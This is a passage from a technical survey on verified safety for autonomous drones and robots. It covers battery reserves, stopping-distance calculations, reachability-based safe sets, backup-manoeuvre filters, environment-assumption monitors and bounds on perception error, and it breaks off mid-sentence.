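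*Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) reports a similarly tight result on hardware. A wheeled robot explored corridors with a budget of 7 kilojoules and had used all of it by the time it got back to its charger. This accuracy is impressive, but running out a metre early is more dangerous for a drone, which would fall, than for a rover, which would only stop.

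Several drones may need the same charger, and the charger may move. *meSch* (Naveed, Dang and colleagues, 2024) adds two checks. The first predicts where a charging rover will be 18 seconds later, then reserves enough energy for a drone to reach the farthest point of an ellipse that should contain the rover with 95% probability. The second requires a minimum gap between arrivals. If two drones would arrive too close together, the one with the least flight time left goes to the charger early.

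In a simulation of this method, four drones made eight charging visits without overlapping or violating the energy limit. With eware alone, drones arrived together twice, and with only the check on arrival times, they violated the energy limit four times. In a simulation with 40 drones, they returned with about 3% of their charge left when the charger was fixed and about 8% when it was moving. The difference is the reserve for uncertainty in the rover's position.

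The theorem guarantees that the energy limit and the gaps hold for the whole mission if they hold at the start, the software can always find a path to the charger, and a controller can complete the landing. The rover could still be outside the 95% ellipse and farther away than the reserve allows, so a designer who wants a firm guarantee needs an absolute limit on the rover's position error or another place to land.

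The March 2025 revision includes two sets of physical flights, one with three quadrotors and a fixed station, the other with two quadrotors and a rover. Calculations and messages took about 0.6 seconds of each 1.5-second decision interval, which is good evidence that the method can run on real hardware. The tests took place indoors, where 17 motion-capture cameras measured positions, and the researchers assumed that recharging was instantaneous. The flights therefore provide little evidence about how the method performs in wind or over long distances, the main factors in the example drone's reserve.

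Work on delivery drones has begun to include wind. *Robust Energy-Aware Routing for Air-Ground Cooperative Multi-UAV Delivery in Wind-Uncertain Environments* (2026) updates its energy estimates during the flight and keeps checking whether the drone can still return. In simulations based on wind records, removing the battery budget hurt performance most, and ignoring the wind increased both aborted missions and failures. *Energy-Aware Wind-Resilient Routing for Truck-Assisted Multi-UAV Delivery under Wind Uncertainty* (2026) counts aborted missions separately from failed returns. This distinction suits a battery module, because a drone that gives up a delivery and gets home has met the safety requirement. The paper also records the smallest energy margin during each flight, which can reveal near misses that a count of successful returns would not show.

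A designer can measure such margins outdoors with a test from *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025). The tester places markers every 100 metres along a straight line, flies the drone to a chosen distance and orders an automatic return. Repeating the test upwind and downwind, with the heaviest payload and the oldest battery the operator will allow, would show how much charge each distance takes.

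## Flying in surroundings that are only partly known

Wind can drain a drone's battery, and it can also push the drone into a wall. Desai and colleagues left wind out of their case study, along with everything else that a complete map of fixed obstacles does not show. Over a real city, the designer lacks four kinds of knowledge, and each permits a different guarantee:

| What the designer does not know | What the designer can still guarantee | Main assumption |
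|---|---|---|
| Where unmapped fixed obstacles are | No collision with them | The sensor detects every obstacle within its range |
| How obstacles will move | The drone has stopped, or is already escaping, before one arrives | A maximum speed for everything that moves |
| How strongly wind will push the drone | No collision with fixed obstacles | A maximum disturbance |
| Which other variables matter | At best an alarm | The variable affects something the drone measures, early enough to respond |

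Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, sorts uncertainty by how much of the environment model is missing. The designer may lack only the values of some parameters, such as the speed of the strongest gust. In a harder case, the designer knows the variables but not how they change, as with a pedestrian's position. In the hardest case, nobody can list all the objects and variables. Measurement and machine learning can often supply missing parameter values, but they help much less with the other two cases.

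### Unseen space counts as occupied

The basic method for unmapped space is to treat everything as a solid obstacle until the sensor shows it to be free. The drone commits to a motion only if a verified manoeuvre, usually braking to a hover, would keep it inside known free space. *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* (2018) expresses this rule in terms of inevitable collision states, from which no command can prevent a crash. A robot should never enter such a state with respect to any unobserved part of its surroundings.

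The rule turns the sensor's range into a speed limit, because the edge of the visible space acts as a wall that retreats as the drone advances. For the example drone, the stopping calculation gives this takeover distance at speed v:

D = v²/8 + 0.4v + 0.46 metres

At 8 m/s this distance is 11.66 metres, so a sensor with a 12-metre range permits that speed. A 6-metre range permits only about 5.2 m/s.

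At 8 m/s, the sensor's 12-metre range leaves a margin of only 0.34 metres, which the drone covers in 0.04 seconds. If the decision module uses a scan older than that, the safe controller will take over even in an empty sky. Buildings can also shorten the useful range. If a corner hides everything beyond the first 6 metres of the street the drone is turning into, the drone must slow to 5.2 m/s there, whatever its sensor's range in the open.

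An aircraft that cannot hover needs a different manoeuvre. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (2025) simulates a fixed-wing drone without satellite navigation, whose position error grows until it can correct its estimate at a landmark. The planner grows trees of routes backwards from landmarks into the known free space. The drone explores only as far as one of these routes can bring it back to a landmark in time.

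### Recomputing the safe set as the map grows

Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, combine this rule with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They assume that nothing in the surroundings moves, that the sensor makes no errors within its range, and that the vehicle's own state is known exactly. Their algorithm works as follows:

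1. The vehicle starts in a small region known to be free, such as a circle with a radius of 1.5 metres. The software treats everything outside it as an obstacle and computes a safe set and a safe controller.
2. The planner steers while the vehicle is inside the safe set. At the boundary, the safe controller takes over.
3. The software adds any space the sensor shows to be free to its map.
4. At regular intervals, it computes a new safe set from the enlarged map. The vehicle uses the old set until the new one is ready.
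5. The process repeats until the vehicle reaches its goal.

If nothing moves, the known free space can only grow, so the old set stays valid. A slow computer therefore makes the vehicle more cautious but no less safe.

The full computation of the safe set took 21 to 52 seconds on average for a simulated car-like robot, so Bajcsy and colleagues added two shortcuts. The software starts from the previous values and resets only the states that have just turned out to be free. It then updates only those states and their neighbours, dropping each one when its value stops changing. Starting from old values can make the safe set smaller than the exact one but never larger. The shortcuts reduced the average time to between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds and unnecessarily excluded about 0.5% of the states or less.

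A one-second computation would still slow the example drone. The safe set would arrive one second after the scan and have to remain in use for another second, by which time its data would be two seconds old. With a sensor range of 12 metres, the drone could then fly at only about 4 m/s.

The simulated robot reached its goal with both planners and both sensors. The safe controller stepped in more often with a camera than with a lidar (a laser scanner), because the camera's narrow view left more unexplored space nearby. In another simulation without protection, a learned planner that steered from camera images drove the robot into a door. With the protection, the robot turned on the spot at the doorway to see more, then went through. A physical TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, hit a chair only without the protection.

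For the physical test, the researchers mapped the room beforehand because live mapping was too slow and inaccurate. They then revealed only the part of the map within the camera's view. The experiment is good evidence that the method can restrain an overconfident planner, but it did not test the method with a map made while the robot moves.

Graphics processors have since removed much of the delay. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, recompute a reachable set with three state variables 112 times a second on a workstation and 66 times a second on an embedded computer. At the lower rate, the example drone could fly at 8 m/s again if the rest of the software added almost no delay. But the solver handles at most four state variables, and the quadrotor model in FaSTrack's tests had ten. Weekly and Bayen's drone test was a simulation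 of six quadcopters around a wildfire.

### Obstacles that move

If obstacles can approach at up to u metres per second, the takeover distance must also cover the distance they travel before the drone stops:

D = v²/8 + 0.4v + 0.46 + u(0.4 + v/4)

At 8 m/s, the example drone may need 2.4 seconds to stop, counting the 0.2 seconds before braking begins. An obstacle approaching at 2 m/s covers 4.8 metres in that time, which raises the takeover distance from 11.66 to 16.46 metres. The 12-metre sensor is then too short for this speed. Solving the formula for v gives the highest speeds each sensor permits:

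| Fastest approach the designer assumes | 12 m sensor | 6 m sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 8.1 m/s | 5.2 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 6.3 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| 8 m/s, such as a similar drone | 3.0 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 0.6 m/s | None, not even hovering |

These limits ensure only that the drone has stopped by the time the obstacle arrives, so the obstacle can still hit it. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) uses passive safety, which requires only that the robot be at rest if a collision happens. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) likewise aims for a robot that is not at fault. It guarantees that the robot responds correctly to predictions of how others will move, but treats the correctness of those predictions as a separate problem.

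Stopping is a reasonable goal for a delivery robot, since people can walk around it. A hovering drone may fall when something hits it, so its designer should look for a manoeuvre that avoids collisions, such as climbing or retreating faster than the obstacle can follow. The drone needs free space for this, and space that was free when the sensor saw it may since have been entered. If the sensor saw an empty courtyard 20 metres across, something entering at 2 m/s could reach the middle five seconds later. The accumulated map that Bajcsy and colleagues use is therefore unsafe once obstacles can move.

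*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) solves this by predicting a separate free region for each future moment. Like eware, the battery filter based on it, gatekeeper checks the planner's trajectory with a safe ending attached, in this case a backup manoeuvre. It accepts the combined trajectory if the drone always stays in the region predicted to be free at that moment and ends in a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. A short simulation is therefore enough to prove safety for all later time. The software first tries the latest time for switching to the backup manoeuvre.

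The proof holds only if space predicted to be free is never occupied, so the designer still needs an upper limit on how fast obstacles can move. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* applies similar reasoning to delayed commands by predicting how the robot and its surroundings will move during the delay.

Trying late switching times avoids some needless stops. Suppose the planner sends the drone across the path of a slowly approaching crane load. Stopping partway would leave the drone in the load's path, so a filter that checks only whether the drone could stop safely after the next check will reject the crossing. With a later switching time, gatekeeper can accept the whole crossing, followed by a stop on the far side. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) identify judging safety by the backup manoeuvre as a common source of excess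 caution. They prove that gatekeeper lets the planner's commands through wherever Model Predictive Shielding, a filter that checks only the next switching time, would.

The main simulation in *gatekeeper* has a helicopter follow the edge of a growing wildfire at 15 m/s. The fire starts with a perimeter of 16 kilometres and spreads at different rates, but only the maximum rate is known. Hovering is unsafe because the fire would catch up, so the backup manoeuvre is to fly directly away faster than the fire can spread. The unprotected planner violated the safety requirement, while gatekeeper kept the helicopter outside the fire. An earlier backup filter was more cautious than gatekeeper, and the planner FASTER got trapped in a pocket of the fire front. Gatekeeper's median computation time was 3.4 milliseconds.

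Agrawal and colleagues also flew a physical quadrotor that mapped unknown surroundings with a depth camera while the software filtered a human pilot's commands. The backup manoeuvre was to stop and turn on the spot. This test is closer to the example drone's task than a test with a map made in advance.

### Wind near obstacles

A gust can weaken the braking and also push the drone towards the wall before the safe controller acts. Suppose gusts can accelerate the example drone at 1 m/s². For the first 0.2 seconds, the drone may accelerate at 5 m/s², going from 8 to 9 m/s over 1.7 metres. It then brakes at only 3 m/s² and needs another 9²/(2 × 3) = 13.5 metres to stop. Including the position error, the takeover distance is 15.5 metres. With a sensor range of 12 metres, the drone's maximum safe speed is about 6.8 m/s.

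If the wind's push rises to 2 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 23.2 metres and the permitted speed falls to 5.3 m/s. A sustained push of 4 m/s² would cancel the braking, so no distance would be enough to stop. The designer has to set the wind limit well below that and prevent take-off when the forecast exceeds the limit.

Wind also adds to the tracking error, and a margin that only just covers that error can leave the drone stuck. If the drone hovers as close to a wall as the check allows, the margin around any new path may already overlap the wall. The check would then reject every path until the battery module triggers a landing. Agrawal and colleagues prevent this by requiring extra clearance around the point where each backup manoeuvre ends.

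Flight data can help the designer model disturbances. In *Practical and Safe Navigation Function Based Motion Planning of UAVs*, Sinhmar, Greiff and Di Cairano (2024) constructed a safety function for a quadrotor from a small set of experiments and assumptions about modelling errors. They tested the method in simulation and on a Crazyflie. The assumptions matter because a few calm flights cannot show how the drone will behave in the strongest gust.

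### Deriving assumptions from the system

So far the designer has chosen a limit on the environment and then worked out how the drone must fly. Introspective environment modelling, which Seshia and colleagues proposed in their earlier paper, reverses this order. It starts from what the system can sense and do, then derives conditions on the environment that are sufficient for safety. These conditions should be as weak as possible, so that they exclude few environments. The system must also be able to check them with little computation, and they must fail early enough for it to respond.

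Seshia's example is a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s past a line of five slower cars, any of which might pull into its lane. He assumes a braking distance of 40 metres. Only cars A and B are within that distance, so the derived assumption concerns those two:

- Car A moves sideways at less than 1 m/s.
- Car B moves sideways at less than 0.5 m/s.

The monitor estimates both speeds from the lidar every few milliseconds and compares them with the limits. If either car exceeds its limit, the self-driving car switches to a degraded mode in which it guarantees a weaker requirement.

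Seshia allows 2 seconds for the car to stop, but braking evenly from 20 m/s over 40 metres takes 4 seconds. The other cars would then have twice as long to drift across, so their limits should be about half as high. Such errors are easy to make by hand, which supports his view that algorithms should derive the assumptions.

He describes one such algorithm for roads divided into cells. It first tries to synthesise a controller that meets the requirement whatever the environment does. If none exists, it builds a graph of all the ways the environment can force a violation and cuts it at the lowest cost, at least T steps before any violation. Each cut edge becomes an assumption that the environment will not make a particular move.

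In a test, one car had to follow another while a third could block its view. With T set to one step, the algorithm found three moves to monitor, and the car would warn its human driver if any of them occurred. The method does not scale well to large problems, and its sensor model is highly simplified.

For the example drone, with a 12-metre sensor range and a speed of 6 m/s, solving the takeover formula for u shows that the drone is safe from a moving collision if nothing approaches faster than 2.4 m/s. The monitor estimates the approach speed of every visible object ten times a second. If one exceeds the limit, the safe controller brakes or starts a verified escape. At 4 m/s the limit would be 5.7 m/s, so flying more slowly lets the designer make a weaker assumption about how fast other objects approach.

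### Learned monitors of operating conditions

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for. For a car, these include road types, speeds and weather. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) notes that this domain can be hard to determine in advance for a system with learned parts. Researchers have therefore tried to learn its boundaries from examples.

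*Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) starts with a requirement on the system's output and looks for inputs that guarantee it. The method trains a decision tree to separate inputs that meet the requirement from those that don't, then turns the tree into a temporal-logic formula that engineers can read. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives the weakest assumption about a neural network's outputs under which the rest of the system is safe, without analysing the network itself. A monitor can check that assumption during operation.

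Other work generates monitors from simulations. Torfah, Junges and colleagues present VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that models an autonomous system and its environment and searches for situations in which the system fails. It works with Scenic, a language for describing probability distributions over scenes. A case study in Seshia's tutorial slides uses both tools in the X-Plane flight simulator to generate a monitor from data. Torfah, Xie and colleagues addressed the same problem in *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (2022), which *ScenicProver* (2025) cites. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) is later work on the topic.

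A learned monitor can detect combinations of conditions that an engineer would miss, but only if those conditions vary in the training data. If every simulated flight takes place in dry air, the monitor cannot learn that ice is dangerous. The monitor is also unverified software, so the designer should let it trigger extra takeovers but never cancel one that the verified decision module has ordered.

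### Safe assumptions can ground the drone

Critics can object that this approach leaves the designer with a bad choice. If the designer assumes that objects might approach at 20 m/s, a drone with a sensor range of 12 metres is limited to 0.6 m/s. If the assumed speed is 30 m/s, the drone could not even hover under its advanced controller. If the designer assumes 2 m/s instead, the drone can do useful work, but the assumption fails when a cyclist approaches at the drone's height.

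*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between soundness and informativeness. Whenever a sound assumption holds, the system is guaranteed to meet its requirement. An informative assumption excludes few environments in which the system would be safe. The paper's method evolves candidate formulas and lets engineers prioritize either goal. On an industrial model, it produced assumptions close enough to the engineers' own to be useful.

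One response is to learn how others actually behave. *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior* (Chen et al., 2019) presents a method that learns a conservative bound covering the environment's possible reactions with high probability. The method verifies the system under this bound and, if verification fails, uses the counterexamples to refine the bound. The paper applies it to a toy multi-robot system and to a lane change, the latter with data from human drivers. Such a bound can be much less restrictive than assuming that every driver might do anything physically possible.

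But a high probability for each encounter may still allow frequent violations. If a speed limit holds in 99.9% of encounters and the drone has 100 encounters a day, the designer should expect a violation about every ten days. Most of these violations need not cause a collision, but the designer can no longer promise that none will. The probability also applies only if the new encounters resemble the data, so a bound learned from weekday pedestrians may not hold during a marathon.

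The objection is strongest against a single fixed bound for the whole city. Setting different bounds for different places reduces speed less, and a route above the rooftops avoids cyclists. The designer would still have to account for birds, cranes and other aircraft. For those, a probabilistic bound is often the only useful one, and the safety claim should then include a probability.

### When an assumption has already failed

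A safety proof no longer applies once one of its assumptions is false, and a monitor cannot restore the proof. Any remaining safety guarantee depends on whether the drone can stop or escape under a weaker assumption that is still true.

Suppose the designer has allowed for gusts of 1 m/s², and the example drone is flying at the permitted 6.8 m/s. If a 2 m/s² gust arrives without warning, the drone may be unable to stop within the 12 metres it has seen, though it could have at 5.3 m/s. The monitor should therefore sound the alarm while gusts are still below 1 m/s², so that the drone has time to slow down. The safe controller may take up to 0.2 seconds to act, and slowing down then takes about 0.5 seconds, even if a limiter prevents the drone from speeding up in the meantime. The designer has to assume that gusts cannot grow from the alarm level to more than 1 m/s² within those 0.7 seconds.

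An obstacle may appear without such warning. At 6 m/s, the drone relies on the assumption that nothing approaches faster than 2.4 m/s. If another drone appears at the edge of the 12-metre range, approaching at 5 m/s, the assumption was false before the monitor could check it. Even if the first drone starts braking 0.1 seconds later, it will still be moving at about 0.8 m/s when the two collide, so even passive safety fails, although braking makes the collision less severe.

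Some unmodelled variables can be detected through their effects. Suppose ice on the propellers reduces the drone's braking from 4 to 3 m/s². A monitor that compares commanded and measured acceleration can detect the loss without identifying ice as the cause, and the decision module can then use the lower figure. But if the drone first brakes hard 11.66 metres from a wall at 8 m/s, the monitor detects the loss too late, and in the worst case the drone hits the wall at about 4.4 m/s. A short braking test after take-off would reveal the problem while the drone still has room to stop.

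## Making decisions when perception may be wrong

The takeover distance of 11.66 metres keeps the example drone safe only if the decision module has the wall's correct position. SOTER's case study avoided this problem by giving the drone a complete map and trustworthy state estimators. A drone in an unmapped street has to detect obstacles as it flies, usually with an unverified neural network. If the decision module depends on that network, so does the safety guarantee, even if the switching logic and the safe controller are verified.

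### How a perception error defeats the takeover distance

If the network misses the wall completely, the decision module detects no danger and leaves the advanced controller in command, so the drone hits the wall at 8 m/s or more.

Suppose the network detects the wall but places it 3 metres too far away. When the reported distance falls to 11.66 metres, the wall is really 8.66 metres away, or 8.36 metres if the position estimate is also wrong by 0.3 metres. In the worst case, as before, the drone covers 1.68 metres before it starts braking and then needs 9.68 metres to stop. It has only 6.68 metres left to brake in, so it hits the wall at about 4.9 m/s.

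Test flights might not reveal this fault. If the position estimate is right and the safe controller brakes at once from 8 m/s, the drone stops 0.66 metres from the wall.

If the network instead places the wall 3 metres too near, the safe controller takes over at 14.66 metres, and the drone loses only time by slowing down early. The designer therefore needs a limit on how far perception can overestimate a distance. If that limit were 3 metres, a takeover distance of 14.66 metres would be enough, although a drone with a 12-metre sensor would have to slow to 6.8 m/s. Such a limit is hard to establish, and it would not help with an obstacle that the network misses altogether.

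Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recognise this as a general difficulty. They want simple, well-understood guards around learned components, but many guards need machine learning themselves to perceive their surroundings. Researchers have developed three main remedies:

| Remedy | What the decision module relies on | What breaks the guarantee |
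|---|---|---|
| Separate detection channel | A simple algorithm that engineers can analyse | Weather or obstacles outside the analysed conditions |
| Perception contract | A stated limit on the network's error | An error larger than the limit |
| Statistically calibrated bound | A limit that held in most of a set of sample environments | Surroundings unlike the samples, or one of the exceptions the guarantee allows |

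### A separate detection channel

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) apply the Simplex idea to perception. Their system for self-driving cars keeps the neural networks for driving but adds a simple obstacle detector that uses lidar and no machine learning. They focused on missed obstacles after reviewing investigations of fatal crashes. In these crashes, automated cars had failed to detect trucks and a crash barrier, and one had disregarded a pedestrian after reclassifying her.

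The detector can be simple because avoiding a collision takes less information than driving. It doesn't need to distinguish a van from a wall. It only has to find how far away an obstacle is, within a known error, and which part of the road it blocks. The system works as follows:

1. The lidar measures distances along a vertical stack of beams.
2. The detector computes the slope between the points where neighbouring beams land. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees, the next point belongs to an obstacle.
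3. The software compares these obstacles with the ones the networks have detected.
4. If the networks have missed an obstacle that the car could hit before it can stop, the car brakes.

Because the detector uses only geometry, the researchers could calculate the smallest obstacle it will always detect at each distance. This gives a speed limit:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the computing delay, and D is the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. For the rear of a car, 0.75 metres high, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 m/s. D is then about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. The designer has to use the distance at which detection is certain, which may be much shorter than the range on the sensor's data sheet.

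Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations, varying the car's speed and its distance from a stationary vehicle. In one set of runs, they deleted that vehicle from the networks' output. The missed detection caused additional collisions only above 17.71 m/s. Below that speed, the runs ended the same way as runs in which the car braked from the start.

They also tested the detector on real lidar recordings from 16 clear-weather scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found them all. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting one vehicle into two. This is strong evidence that the detector works in clear weather, though it would be stronger if someone else had judged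 the disputed cases.

The speed limit is slightly too high. The longest measured computing times for the detector and the fault check add up to about 0.048 seconds, not 0.01. With this longer delay, which still leaves out the time waiting for a lidar scan, the formula gives 17.4 m/s.

Weather has a much larger effect. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. If the example drone's 12-metre range shrank by the same factors, haze would limit the drone to about 1.3 m/s, and fog would ground it. The detector can also miss light-absorbing surfaces and transparent ones such as glass. The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away.

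### Adapting the channel to a drone

The slope test needs a beam that hits the ground in front of the obstacle, so it doesn't suit a drone flying between buildings. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing*, adapted the method for an air taxi with a lidar underneath. While the ground is out of range, the software treats everything the lidar detects as an obstacle. Detection is certain if each dimension of the obstacle's surface is at least

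2 × distance × angle between beams (in radians)

With beams 1 degree apart, an object 12 metres away must be at least 42 centimetres wide to guarantee detection. Detection of a cable 2 centimetres thick is guaranteed only within 57 centimetres, which is far too close for the example drone to stop in time. To guarantee detection of a 10-centimetre object at 12 metres, the beams would have to be no more than about 0.24 degrees apart. For thinner objects, the designer needs a map of cables, a different sensor or a route that avoids them.

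When the air taxi's detector finds an obstacle that the main software has missed, and there is a risk of collision, the taxi stops and hovers. How fast it may descend depends on how hard it can brake. The original braking figure was a fixed worst case of 1.34 m/s², which allowed for wind, a full load and two failed engines. In its place, the software now uses the lowest of the flight controller's recent estimates, which are continually updated from the aircraft's actual motion and can reach 4.69 m/s². In a simulated descent from 100 metres with no obstacles, the change shortened the landing by 34.2%.

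The fixed figure is safer. Suppose detection is certain within 20 metres and the taxi descends at 13.7 m/s, a speed from which it can stop within that distance by braking at 4.69 m/s² (ignoring the computing delay). If two engines then fail and a gust hits, reducing braking to 1.34 m/s², the taxi needs 70 metres to stop. The researchers acknowledge this brief unsafe state. They observed no collisions in their simulations, but instead of running a neural network, they assumed it had missed every obstacle. If the obstacle stays in the landing path and the main software still fails to detect it, a person has to step in, and a drone low on charge may not have time for that.

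The example drone's decision module could use such a lidar channel directly for its takeover test. The network could then add obstacles but never remove one that the lidar had found. This rule is stricter than the one in *Perception Simplex*, where the car releases the brakes once the networks also detect the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. *Perception Simplex* defends this design by arguing that hitting a deer on the road may be better than swerving into traffic. A drone over a city rarely faces that choice, so the stricter rule suits it better.

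A separate channel can't enforce a requirement that depends on what an object is. If the drone must stay 10 metres from people but only 2.3 metres from walls, the lidar detector can't determine which distance applies. The designer can treat every unidentified object as a person, which would keep the drone out of many streets, or rely on the network to determine when the drone must stay 10 metres away rather than 2.3. In the second case, a network error could bring the drone within 10 metres of a person, but the lidar channel would still prevent a collision.

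### Perception contracts

If the decision module must use the network's output, the designer can state how wrong that output may be and build the controller to tolerate it. A perception contract does this formally. For each true state x, it gives a set M(x) of outputs that the network may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

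- Conformance: in every safe state and every environmental condition the contract covers, the network's output lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller acts on any output in M(x), the system stays in the safe set.

If the example drone's contract allows the network to overestimate a distance by up to 10 centimetres plus 5%, the tolerance in the Waymo test above, a wall 11.66 metres away could appear to be 12.34 metres away. The safe controller therefore has to take over at a reported distance of 12.34 metres. With a 12-metre sensor, the drone has to slow to about 7.9 m/s. This calculation proves correctness. Conformance is harder to prove because nobody has a complete mathematical description of the images a street can produce, so researchers usually test it on recorded data.

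During a flight, the decision module knows the network's output but not the true state, so it has to use the contract in reverse. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a learned function that takes a perceived value and returns a bound on its error. Miao, Darir and Mitra take a similar approach for a simulated car that uses cameras to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead:

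1. Before the drive, they record the networks' outputs alongside the true states in different weather and road conditions.
2. From these data they train a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of possible answers instead of one. It estimates which true states could have produced a given output.
3. During the drive, the software selects the most dangerous of these states, such as the one in which the car ahead is closest.
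4. The controller acts as though that state were the true one.

Miao and colleagues tested this on 45 scenarios in which the original system had violated safety. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them, or 73%, and in the corrected scenarios the car took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to an estimated range that did not contain the true state. The small delay is encouraging, but a method that fails in 27% of these scenarios can't serve as the verified part of an RTA module. The estimated range also comes from a neural network, so it needs as much scrutiny as the network it corrects.

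A contract can also help identify when a drone shouldn't fly. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its algorithm refines the contract until it identifies the states and environmental conditions in which the flight is safe. It can also find conditions that may make the flight unsafe, such as a low sun. An assumption about the sun's position is particularly useful because the drone can calculate that position from the time and its location, without relying on the camera.

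### Statistically calibrated bounds

A contract's error limit is often based on the largest error in a set of tests, which does not show how often errors on a new street will exceed it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses errors from past samples to calculate a bound that the error on a new sample will satisfy with a chosen probability, provided that the new sample comes from the same source.

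Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, used it for a four-legged robot that crosses rooms full of chairs. A trained network draws a box around each chair, and the method finds out how much larger the boxes need to be:

1. The researchers generated 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs each.
2. In each room, they ran the network from a fixed set of 2,000 sampled positions and found the smallest enlargement that would make the boxes cover every visible chair from all those positions.
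3. They sorted the 400 results. For an 85% guarantee, the basic method takes the 341st smallest. They used a slightly stricter value, so that they could be 99% confident of having drawn a good enough set of rooms.
4. The robot enlarges every box by that amount and plans its route around the enlarged boxes.

The boxes were enlarged by 0.73 metres on each side. As the robot moves, it treats as occupied only the space that falls inside the boxes from every view, so the blocked area soon shrinks. In 30 real room layouts, the robot avoided collisions in 90% of trials, which is consistent with the 85% guarantee.

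The second step matters because a robot that uses different boxes takes a different path and sees the chairs from different angles, so errors measured along its old path no longer apply. Dixit and colleagues compared their method with one that averaged over positions instead of taking the worst one. The averaging method enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 metres. It misclassified occupied space as free in every real-world trial, and the robot hit a chair in half of them.

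Using some of the sample rooms for extra training can reduce the enlargement, but it leaves fewer rooms for calibration. In simulation, with 200 rooms for each purpose, the enlargement was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 rooms for training and 100 for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 metres and the robot reached its goal in 76% of rooms.

An 85% guarantee is far too low for a drone flying over a city. The guarantee applies to each new environment, so a drone with a 15% chance of failure in each of ten independent environments would get through all ten safely only about 20% of the time. To guarantee a failure probability of at most ε, the basic method needs at least 1/ε − 1 sample environments, which means 999 for a 99.9% guarantee and 999,999 for a guarantee of at most one failure in a million. With the minimum number, the bound is the largest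 error in the sample, so one unusual street could make it too large to be useful.

The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still and that new rooms resemble the sample rooms. Dixit and colleagues used chairs the network had not seen before, but only in an 8-metre room, so the result does not cover other obstacles such as scaffolding. A calibrated bound can improve a detector whose error limit nobody can prove, but the designer should keep a separate channel for collisions wherever one is available.

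### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Contracts and calibrated bounds cover only the conditions in which someone collected data, so the drone needs a way to detect when it has left those conditions. A common type of monitor compares the current image, or the network's internal response to it, with a summary of the training data and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. Other monitors look for contradictions, such as a wall that vanishes between two images or shows up in the lidar data but not in the camera image. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, presents such monitors as a way to tolerate faults that remain after training and testing.

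The rest of the software needs the alarm in a form it can use. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful object as fact. The decision module can then treat the affected space as occupied, just as it treats space no sensor has observed yet.

After the alarm, the safe controller must not depend on the sensor that has failed. Suppose low sun blinds the example drone's camera. If nothing in the surroundings moves, the drone can still brake within the space it last detected as free, using its motion sensors to measure its deceleration. To hover afterwards, it needs another source of position, such as satellite navigation, or it will drift. To land, it needs a height sensor and a way to check the ground without the camera. The designer has to verify a response to the loss of each sensor.

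The drone also needs enough free space to cover the monitor's delay. If a limiter caps the speed at 8 m/s, the takeover distance is 9.9 metres. If the monitor takes half a second to detect the problem, the drone may fly another 4 metres on bad data, so the distance grows to 13.9 metres.

Faster alarms tend to be less reliable. If the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of good images and checks ten a second, it will stop the drone about every 10 seconds. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about once in 28 hours if the false alarms were independent, but it would delay each stop by 0.2 seconds, during which the drone flies 1.6 metres. In practice, false alarms are rarely independent, because whatever makes one image look strange is usually still there in the next.

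A monitor of this kind can't catch every mistake, because a network may also misread an ordinary scene. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't show that the path is clear.

### When the planner can try again

As with the route checker, repeated attempts can weaken a check that is right only with a certain probability. Many learned planners produce several proposals, and the robot executes the first one that passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) shows how this can cause a seemingly reliable check to fail. The preprint, marked "Draft v0.5", contains proofs but no experiments.

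Suppose a check wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals. If the planner submits k unsafe proposals and the check's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

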